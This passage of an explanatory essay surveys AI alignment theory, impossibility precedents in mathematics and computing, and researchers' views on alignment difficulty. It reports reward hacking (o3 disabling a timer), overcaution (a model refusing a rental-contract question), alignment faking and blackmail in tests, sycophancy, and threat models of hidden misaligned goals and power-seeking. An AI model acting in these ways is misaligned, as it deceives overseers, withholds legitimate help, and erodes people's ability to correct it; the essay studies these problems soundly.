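1. Raise them all to 101, and add a million people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The original people are better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
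2. Replace that population with an equally large one in which everybody has a welfare of 2. Total and average welfare are both higher and the inequality has gone, so this is no worse either.
3. Raise everybody to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Yet 1,000 very happy people seem at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three judgements imply that the final population is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it isn't. An objective function gives every outcome a score, so it must violate at least one of these judgements. Learning the function from human feedback would not help, because the supervisors' choices contain the same conflict.

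This matters for systems that allocate medical care or choose military targets. Eckersley points out that it also applies to measures public bodies already use, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments.

Eckersley's remedy is to make the objective uncertain. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to different complete rankings of outcomes. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 percent, and the largest must be at least 25 percent. For a cycle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n. Such a system could act when one option is clearly ahead and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a powerful AI with an uncertain objective would be less likely to disempower people who might oppose it. The person it asks will face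 the same conflict, though people can at least discuss a hard case and take responsibility for the decision.

His argument is convincing against a complete and certain ranking of all possible worlds, but it hardly applies to an assistant that books flights, which never needs to compare populations of different sizes.

### Agreeing on a procedure

People who cannot agree on values may still agree on how to settle their disputes. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to find the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling go further and argue that the proper target for alignment is the principles that come out of a fair process.

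One candidate for such a process is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to AI. People choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who could turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant, for example, has a reason to choose rules for a housing assistant that treat both decently. Another candidate is the "moral graph" in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which collects a population's values and reconciles them into a single target. The paper requires, among other things, that the people affected endorse the result and that it be hard for a well-resourced outsider to influence.

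Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. People can disagree about that too. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether those affected or experts in ethics should decide. But moving the problem can make it easier. People who disagree bitterly about abortion often accept the result of the same election. A procedure that combines rankings will violate one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, but voters rarely mind that every election with three or more candidates does too.

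Applying the principles is harder than agreeing on them. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* argues that it is often unclear whether an AI has upheld a principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias involves judgement. Großmann cites researchers who removed a language system's association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

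*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases, and argues that annotators have too much discretion and receive too little scrutiny. Judges usually have to publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Developers could adopt both practices for annotation.

### Inferring what one person wants

An AI that acts for one person, its principal, doesn't have to combine different people's preferences, but it still has to work out what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can never do this from the person's behaviour alone.

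They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could hold, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can call, in which case they compare hands, or fold and let him win. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and expects, given her cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and expects, given his confidence, that she will lose. Her choice fits both preferences, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

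If we watched Alice play other hands, and she saw Bob's cards and called only when she knew she would win, we could conclude that she wants money only by assuming that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behaviour as p(R), where neither p nor R can be observed. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes.

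Let −R be the opposite reward function, and define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Someone who competently pursues money and someone who wants to lose money but is systematically terrible at it will act identically in every situation. More observation can't help an AI tell them apart, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in all circumstances. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner, which turns rewards into actions, might ignore it.

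Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle what a person wants either. Here the simplest explanation is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The opposite preferences are about as simple as the real ones, because describing them adds only two minus signs to the program. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just behaves that way is among the simplest.

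The true account is probably longer, because it must describe every human bias in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence of such biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They argue that people cannot have derived these assumptions from observation alone. For example, we assume that somebody who touches a hot stove did not want to get burned. Asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because speech is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume that speakers usually mean what they say.

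The theorem therefore shows that an AI needs more than behavioural data to find people's preferences, not that people have no definite preferences. Developers can supply assumptions directly, or train a system on human judgements that already contain them. The results should be most reliable where nearly everyone shares the assumptions, as with the stove. They will be less reliable where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as whether a gambler who has lost his savings wants to keep gambling.

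### Following intentions

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by aligning AI with what its principal intends. This is often clear enough without a theory of value. METR's testers, for example, clearly wanted a fast program and not one that disabled the timer.

Großmann notes that in less obvious cases, an "intention" could be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies in advance which of these counts, almost any bad result can later be called unintended. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later caused a disaster, people judging by results would have to call that AI misaligned, even though it had done what its users wanted and they would have been delighted at the time.

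Großmann recommends judging an action by what was knowable at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. Researchers can then test whether an AI is aligned with its principal's intentions, but such alignment is not sufficient, because a principal can intend harm. Gabriel and Keeling add that an AI's actions affect many people other than the user, and that the user's intentions give those people no reason to accept what it does. A workable version of alignment with intentions therefore needs limits on what a principal may ask for, and those limits have to come from something other than the principal's intentions, such as the law.

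### When the system changes the values

An AI that tries to satisfy people can also change what satisfies them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model an AI that can override a person's behaviour. If the person is not perfectly rational, the AI can take over their decisions and so score higher on the preferences it has inferred. It may score higher still by making the person behave like someone whose wishes are easier to fulfil. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulative advertising as a very mild version of this, in which a system persuades people to buy a product and then infers that they really like it.

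Großmann calls the general problem "performative target shift". It is worse than an ordinary change in what people want. When a patient changes her mind about surgery, her doctor can simply follow her new wishes, because the doctor was not trying to make them easier to follow. But a news app might please 60 percent of its readers with articles on subjects they already care about, and 95 percent if it first gave them a taste for celebrity gossip, which is cheap and plentiful. This would be a success by the readers' new values, but might not be by their old ones.

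Always using the old values would also count against an app that taught somebody to love opera, and always using the new ones rewards manipulation. Developers therefore need some way to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate, and one partial test is whether people would object if they knew what the system was doing and why. This test would rule out the gossip scheme if readers resented it, but not if the app had also taught them to approve of it.

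*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* describes a small real case in which positive user feedback made an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. Many users rated the update highly, but it had some serious harmful effects and OpenAI withdrew it. The users' approval was a poor measure of their interests, but OpenAI could still recognise the mistake by another standard.

### Großmann's larger argument

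The lack of a fixed target is the first of Großmann's three claims. The second is that nobody can guarantee a system will meet even a fixed target in every situation, partly because verification has limits and partly because harmless abilities overlap with dangerous ones. For example, an AI building a secure chat program might notice an unknown flaw in a standard software library and avoid it, but the unusual workaround could reveal the flaw to an attacker.

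His third claim is that even perfectly aligned systems could produce a bad society. He cites a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. The software sends more police to one district, they record more crime there, and the software responds by sending even more. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who built teams of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude. The teams achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

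Großmann concludes that developers and institutions should not wait for a solution before limiting the harm from AI. His third claim is the most persuasive, because we already know that well-meaning people can form a destructive market or crowd. But it is hard to reconcile with the first. Calling runaway policing a harm requires some standard for judging societies, which Großmann expects his readers to share. If human values are definite enough to show that these outcomes are bad, they can give AI at least part of a target.

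### Alignment as a continuing process

Großmann favours a definition by McKinlay and colleagues, who call value alignment "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes a similar case by comparing alignment to parenting and marriage, in which people never finish adjusting to each other. It also cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who describes AI safety as a "wicked problem".

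The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber set out this idea in 1973 to describe problems such as urban poverty and where to route highways. A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, because how people describe it depends on what they think should be done. The work has no definite end, and there is no decisive test of a proposed solution. Every serious attempt also has lasting consequences, so planners can't experiment freely. Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or winning at chess.

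Choosing values for AI fits this description well, but much of alignment does not. Whether o3 disabled a timer has a definite answer, and so does the question of whether a new training method makes it do so less often. Researchers can solve tame problems like these while the argument about values continues.

Legislatures and courts already apply rules without a settled theory of value. A commenter on the category-mistake post observes that most societies have a fairly consistent rule that capable adults may run their own lives as long as they don't seriously harm others, and that AI companies' usage policies contain much the same rule. The National Health Service still compares treatments using a measure that must conflict with somebody's moral intuitions, and officials can make exceptions or revise the measure.

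Institutions cope with unsettled values partly because their mistakes develop slowly enough to notice and can usually be reversed. AI may weaken both protections. Großmann notes that many public bodies rely on comments and applications taking effort to submit, and that AI could overwhelm these bodies by removing most of that effort. A sufficiently powerful system could also prevent any later correction.

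People who see alignment as a process therefore need every powerful system, at a minimum, to leave humans able to discover mistakes, change their minds and correct the system. This is a much narrower target than human values, and people with very different values have reason to want it, though they may still disagree about who should have the power to correct the system.

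## What happened in other fields when a goal was proved impossible?

Keeping AI correctable is a narrower goal than giving it human values, and other fields have sometimes succeeded by narrowing an impossible goal. In arguments about alignment, though, optimists tend to cite aeroplanes, which some eminent scientists had dismissed, and pessimists cite perpetual motion, which inventors pursued in vain for centuries. To learn from such comparisons, we need to know what somebody proved, which requirement people then dropped, and whether they still got what they wanted.

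### Goals that people changed

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts on several computers, which must agree on which of two withdrawals came first. Messages between them can take any length of time. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if even one computer may crash, no protocol that makes no random choices can guarantee both that the computers reach a decision and that they all reach the same one.

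A crashed computer looks the same as a slow one. If the others wait for its message, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may have decided differently. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that some starting points leave both decisions open. From any such undecided state, an unlucky order of messages can lead to another undecided state, even if every message eventually arrives.

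Michael Ben-Or, who knew of the result before its journal publication, let the computers flip coins whenever they are split. In a simplified version with five computers, all five coins match one time in 16, so the chance that the computers are still split after 100 rounds is below 0.2 percent. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer instead assumed that messages eventually start to arrive on time. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however slow the network, and finish once it recovers if enough computers are working. Cloud databases now rely on protocols of this kind.

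Both solutions still require the computers to agree, but don't guarantee when they will finish. That suits a bank, which would rather have a late record than two conflicting ones. An AI system that stops and asks a person whenever it is unsure would make a similar tradeoff. This works only where waiting is safe, and a developer with rivals may not want to wait.

Program verification continued after Rice's theorem because engineers stopped trying to check every program and wrote particular ones so that they could be proved correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The work took roughly 20 person-years. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler that translates C into processor instructions, comes with a proof that the translation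 preserves what the program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers on random programs. They found no errors in CompCert's optimising stages after six years of processor time, but found some in those of every other compiler they tested.

These proofs depend on their assumptions. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which seL4's proof did not model. A larger obstacle to repeating this success with AI is that nobody writes a neural network line by line, as seL4's programmers wrote their code. They could also state exactly what the code should do, but "do what the user intends" is not yet a specification that a proof can use. Verifying an ordinary program that limits what the network can access would be more realistic.

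The third example comes from cryptography. To obfuscate a program is to scramble its code so that people can run it without learning how it works. Ideally, they would learn nothing from the code that they could not learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs:

- C outputs a secret number β if its input is another secret number α, and outputs 0 otherwise.
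- D takes a program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β.

Someone who can only run these programs will almost certainly never guess α, so C will look like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can feed it to D and learn that C doesn't always output 0. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that nobody can obfuscate.

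They also proposed a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. It was unclear whether this was possible or useful. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first plausible method in 2013, and others soon showed that the weaker goal was enough to build a large part of cryptography. Attackers broke several early versions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai found a method that is secure if certain well-studied problems are hard. It is still far too slow for everyday use.

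This may be the most encouraging precedent for alignment, because the replacement goal looked almost worthless at first. But the work took 19 years, and cryptographers lost little more than a published paper when a scheme was broken.

### Goals that people lost

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to put mathematics beyond doubt. Mathematicians would write all of it in a formal system and then prove, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the system never produces a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that this plan could not work as Hilbert had conceived it. Any consistent system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

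Gerhard Gentzen recovered part of the plan in 1936 by allowing one principle that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic. Under this principle, every descending sequence in a particular ordering of infinite numbers must end. Gentzen gave each proof in arithmetic one of these numbers, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller number. Repeating this would produce an endless descent, which the principle rules out, so arithmetic is consistent if the principle is true. But arithmetic cannot prove the principle. Gumbau Mezquita's chain of AI supervisors has the same difficulty, since each added supervisor needs something further to show that it can be trusted.

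Mathematics flourished anyway, because hardly any of it had depended on the guarantee Hilbert wanted. Mathematicians also kept his idea that proofs should be checkable by mechanical rules, and they now use software such as Lean to do the checking.

Squaring the circle means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass in finitely many steps. Those tools can produce only lengths that solve certain polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no such equation, so the construction is impossible. An approximate construction can use 355/113 for π. For a circle with a radius of one kilometre, the side of the square is wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre, so surveyors don't need the exact construction.

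A perpetual motion machine would do useful work for ever without a source of energy. The physical law that rules it out rests on an enormous number of observations, not a mathematical proof. Relaxing the goal does not help much. A solar-powered clock that needs no winding is no use to somebody who wanted free energy, and neither is a machine that returns 99 percent of the energy put into it. But the impossibility itself was useful to engineers. In 1824 Sadi Carnot reasoned that an engine above a certain efficiency would make perpetual motion possible, so no engine can exceed it. For steam at 500 °C and surroundings at 25 °C, the modern form of his limit is about 61 percent, so designers know not to aim higher.

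### Impossibilities that nobody had proved

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, although the astronomer Simon Newcomb had given a reason in 1901 to doubt that large flying machines would work. If we double every dimension of a machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much. The geometry is correct, but lift also depends on speed and wing shape, and engines were getting lighter.

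People already knew from birds that something heavier than air can fly. Alignment has no example as clear. Parents usually look after children who understand much less than they do, but nobody built the parents, and not all of them are reliable. The Wrights also made hundreds of glides before they added an engine, and most of their failures did little harm.

A more recent example involves problems that computer scientists believed were slow to solve. In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody improved either exponent. Many researchers accepted the hypotheses that nobody could, and used them to argue that other problems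 were slow too.

Bill Gasarch's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note he wrote about two years earlier on why he believed the hypotheses named in its title. His reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. He wished for a stronger reason, like the theorem that a fast method for one famous problem would give fast methods for thousands of others.

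Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which they simplified and strengthened. It solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and the shortest-path problem in about n^2.9995.

Earlier proofs that 3SUM needs about n² steps covered only methods that learn about the numbers by testing combinations of three at a time. There was already evidence that this restriction mattered, because about n(log n)² tests are enough when each test can combine six numbers. The new algorithm avoids the restriction by turning the problem into one of counting triangles in a network, which it does with matrix multiplication. Agarwal's result has a similar restriction, because it covers only checkers that see just a system's outputs.

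Researchers had shown that a fast method for the triangle problem would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Then Claude found a faster way to count the triangles, and the same results gave faster algorithms for every problem connected to it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other ingredients, without success. Claude's method builds on an algorithm from 1982, so the algorithm it needed had been available for decades, as in Yudkowsky's example of the sigmoid.

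The practical gain is negligible so far. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that reduction. If researchers refuted an impossibility claim about alignment in the same way, a solution could still need too many resources to be practical.

Later in October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some positive number c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new method is faster than that but does not speed up the solution of other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. It adds that the conclusions people drew from the hypothesis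 may still be true. Similarly, alignment may be impossible even if a particular argument for its impossibility is flawed.

One of the conjectured impossibilities, the Unique Games Conjecture, was proved. It concerns puzzles in which each condition links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the theorem, which OpenAI established with a computer-checked proof. For example, the theorem shows that distinguishing puzzles in which at least 99 percent of the conditions can hold together from those in which at most 1 percent can is at least as hard as 3-SAT. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recalls that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did. Gasarch had believed this conjecture and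 the three that failed, so he was right about one of the four.

These cases are not a random sample of unproved beliefs, so they don't show how often such beliefs turn out to be false. They do show that experts' failure to find a method for decades is weak evidence that none exists, even when the problem is well defined. Alignment is not well defined, which also limits what AI's success in mathematics implies about it. A computer can check a proof in Lean step by step, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a superintelligence is aligned.

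Aaronson also describes the answer to a question he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007. They wanted to know whether, for every operation a quantum computer might perform, some table of ordinary yes-or-no answers would let it perform the operation quickly. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's paper proves that it is yes. The proof shows that the table exists but gives no efficient way to construct it, so the result has little immediate use.

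### When the answer is no

The invariant subspace problem shows that researchers can settle a long-standing question without getting the answer many of them hoped for. A linear operator moves the points of a space according to a simple kind of rule. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every linear operator keeps the points of at least one line on that line. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space where lengths and angles still make sense, also keeps the points of some closed subspace inside that subspace. The subspace must be smaller than the whole space and contain more than just zero.

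Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Mathematicians proved in 1954 that all compact operators, which resemble finite-dimensional ones, have such a subspace, and in 1973 they extended this to a wider class. In the 1980s they found operators without one in some more general spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but withdrew it when somebody found a gap. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves some do not.

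Claude's counterexample is the limit of a sequence of operators. Each operator in the sequence keeps a finite-dimensional subspace in place, and these subspaces keep growing, but the limit keeps none in place. Alignment methods could similarly work on one generation of AI after another and then fail on a later one, though nothing in the mathematics makes this likely.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem answers the original question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how both were checked. Three independent programs accepted the proof, and the definitions matched the Hilbert-space problem. The result therefore contradicts two 2023 papers that had answered yes to that problem. A proof that an AI system is safe would need the same two checks,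 and comparing the formal definition of "safe" with what people mean by it would be much harder.

The older theorems remain true, and anyone who can choose the operator can choose a compact one. Developers can similarly choose which AI system to build. A proof that no superintelligence can be aligned would be a reason not to build one.

### Which cases resemble alignment?

Remmelt Ellen argues that safe AGI could be the perpetual motion machine of our time, and that people who keep testing new designs that might be safe are using much the same method as medieval inventors who kept testing new wheels. Ellen concedes that alignment could instead be like flight or the Moon landing, extremely hard but solvable. Ellen proposes that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists should spend a few million on investigating whether none exists.

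The comparison with perpetual motion has several weak points. Physicists have a well-tested law that covers every possible machine, but AI researchers have no equivalent. Landry and Ellen's argument that self-sufficient AI must eventually destroy humanity would be one if it were sound. Landry estimates that such AI would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years, but whether it would do so also depends on how fast people could correct the damage. Twenty years without a solution to alignment is also weak evidence that none exists, given how long 3SUM went without a faster algorithm. And a machine that nearly achieves perpetual motion is only an efficient machine, while an AI system that is safe for a limited period or a limited range of tasks could be very valuable.

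But Ellen's standard is safety over decades to centuries, which makes the comparison stronger. An inventor who oils a wheel's bearings will see it turn for longer each time and may think the goal is getting closer. Falling rates of misconduct in AI tests could mislead researchers in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that their methods keep working as systems become more capable.

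Much therefore depends on which requirements people can relax. Developers can get most of what they want without general guarantees, but they can't give up people's ability to correct a very powerful system, just as a bank can't accept two conflicting balances. Nobody has yet shown that people could keep that ability with a superintelligence.

Alignment differs most from the successful cases in how much harm a failure could do. A stalled consensus protocol can retry, and programmers can patch a compiler. Most faults in current AI systems can also be fixed, so for now researchers can learn from their mistakes, much as the Wrights did. The Wrights could learn about powered flight from gliders because the same forces act on both. More capable AI systems may fail in new ways, and if Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try, researchers will be unable to learn this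 way when they most need to.

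## How hard do researchers now think alignment is, and on what evidence?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies how neural networks work internally, has also compared alignment with famous problems of the past. In 2023 he drew a graph of how hard AI safety might be. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses it to explain his own position. Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that looks for ways in which the company's alignment methods could fail. The graph has five labels, which mean roughly this:

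1. Trivial: companies solve the problem in the ordinary course of improving their products.
2. Steam engine: early boilers often exploded, and engineers took more than a century to make them safe.
3. Apollo: people already understood the physics of reaching the Moon, but getting there took hundreds of thousands of workers.
4. P versus NP: this famous question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It has been open since 1971, and nobody knows which approach will settle it.
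5. Impossible.

The scale combines how much work a problem takes with how well people know what work would solve it. Apollo needed far more work than the steam engine. P versus NP has probably taken much less work than Apollo, but it is harder because nobody knows how to turn more money into an answer. The scale also leaves out how many attempts people get. Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because each one killed only a few people. The steam engine would have been a much harder problem if the first explosion had killed everybody.

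Few researchers have placed themselves on the scale, but their statements suggest rough positions. The AI researcher Quintin Pope is near the trivial end, having told the podcaster Liron Shapira, "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved." Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is a real possibility. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he says it could come close. Yampolskiy and Landry, who argue that lasting control of advanced AI is impossible, belong at the far end.

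Most of these people specialise in AI safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a wider group who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them read a description of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and 57 percent of those respondents called the problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. That answer is consistent with any label from "steam engine" to "impossible". The survey also dates from late 2023, before most of the evidence that has changed specialists' minds.

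### Why some researchers are less worried

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in AI safety in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he expected current strategies to be enough.

One of his reasons is that language models pick up human values from human writing. In 2019 the prominent AI researchers Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever understand such values. The leading method then was trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models are first trained to predict huge amounts of human text, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they now understand human values "fairly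 innately".

This is progress on one part of the problem, since an AI can hardly do what people want without knowing what that is. But an AI can also understand what people want and do something else. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to cheat matched the user's intention, o3 correctly said no every time.

Garriga-Alonso's other reason is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

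If they are right, there is no first critical try of the kind Yudkowsky fears. Smooth progress so far is good evidence that next year's models will resemble this year's. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a system first becomes able to escape correction, because steady improvement could still lead to an abrupt change once a system reaches that point.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has changed his estimate more than anyone else discussed here. In January 2026 he lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using AI to supervise AI.

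By July Dalrymple's estimate was 5 percent, according to the podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026). He had proposed Guaranteed Safe AI two years earlier and still considered proofs essential, but he was moving away from formal verification as his main agenda. He had also stopped believing that the world would coordinate on using AI safely. He now saw the crucial question as whether aligned AI systems could recognise shared notions of good, form defensive coalitions, and resist training that rewards them for fooling their graders. His low estimate therefore depends heavily on AI systems having good character and keeping it as they become more powerful.

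### Three ways training could go wrong

Hubinger also thinks well of current models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably choose Claude. He worries about faults that people cannot detect, and says that if the only task left is to train away ones they can easily detect, such as reward hacking, then alignment is at most a steam-engine problem.

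At the beginning of 2024 he described three ways in which training might produce such faults, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- Pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, creates a misaligned agent by itself: 5–10 percent.
- Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, accidentally selects a misaligned character from the many that a language model can imitate: 10–15 percent.
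- Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world create an agent that seeks power: 20–25 percent.

By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure, for the danger that had worried him least, to 1–5 percent. He had argued in early 2023 that a system trained purely to predict would remain a predictor, with no aims of its own, and this had stayed true as models grew much larger. He did not revise the other two figures. If the three dangers were independent, the revision would lower the chance that at least one was catastrophic only from 32–43 percent to 29–39 percent.

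The second danger has already appeared in a mild form. Some models have pretended to be aligned or blackmailed people in tests, but they were easy to catch, partly because they wrote down their bad reasons in the reasoning that testers can read. Hubinger expects later ones to hide better. One reason is that models are getting better at recognising tests. His other reason is more speculative, and involves four characters that a model could play:

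1. An aligned AI from fiction, less capable than a human.
2. A misaligned AI from fiction, less capable than a human.
3. An aligned superintelligence, as the model imagines a real one would behave.
4. A misaligned superintelligence, imagined in the same way.

A weak model is bad at playing a superintelligence, so the third and fourth characters score poorly and training favours the first two. Training starts to favour the third and fourth once the model is strong enough to play them well. The blackmailing models resemble the second character. The fourth would be much harder to detect because it would behave less like a film villain. This is a reason to expect misaligned characters to become better hidden, but it does not show that they will become more common than aligned ones.

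The third danger is the one Hubinger still considers most serious:

1. Companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on long tasks that affect the world, such as running a business.
2. Doing such tasks well requires a coherent agent that pursues goals over a long time.
3. Most agents with long-term goals would pretend to be aligned during training, so that training leaves those goals alone.
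4. Once an agent is pretending, its scores no longer depend on its real goals, so these can drift anywhere.

He mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending business. Developers use it only to measure models, but training on something like it would directly reward acquiring resources and influence. In November 2025 he thought developers had done too little of this kind of training for anyone to have seen the danger properly.

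The argument is weakest at the third step. An agent that already wanted what its developers intended would have nothing to hide, and would have good reason to protect its goals. The third step therefore does little harm if models absorb decent values from human text and keep them while they learn to plan, but it could be disastrous if long tasks reshape their goals before anyone notices.

Some researchers are reassured by how short they expect AI training tasks to be. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, discussed this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The host recalled an argument by Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, that models will train on tasks of a week, or a month at most, which is too short for taking over the world to be a successful strategy. Irving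 thinks this is completely wrong, because a plan that takes several years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, including writing the plan. He adds that gathering resources is an ordinary part of planning, and that developers are working hard to make models better at planning.

### What nobody has tested

Leike, one of the more optimistic researchers, told Transformer that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found that basic methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise work they can't check directly, work better than he expected. But he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Hubinger says much the same. In late 2025 people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record, even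 when it was long enough that they wanted help from another AI.

AI has since surpassed mathematicians on some famous problems. Overseeing AI on these problems is a mild test because computers can check proofs, which they can't do for work such as a business plan.

Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point. He has seen good behaviour fail to carry over in a simpler case. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, which it did fairly well. The team then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but when Irving recently asked one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models an ordinary question about his rental contract, it refused to answer, treating the question as a possible cyberattack.

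He also describes an obstacle that more capable models may not remove. One proposal for supervising a system smarter than its supervisors is to have two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will win. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know the background. She found several ways for the dishonest side to win and fixed them one by one until she reached one she couldn't fix.

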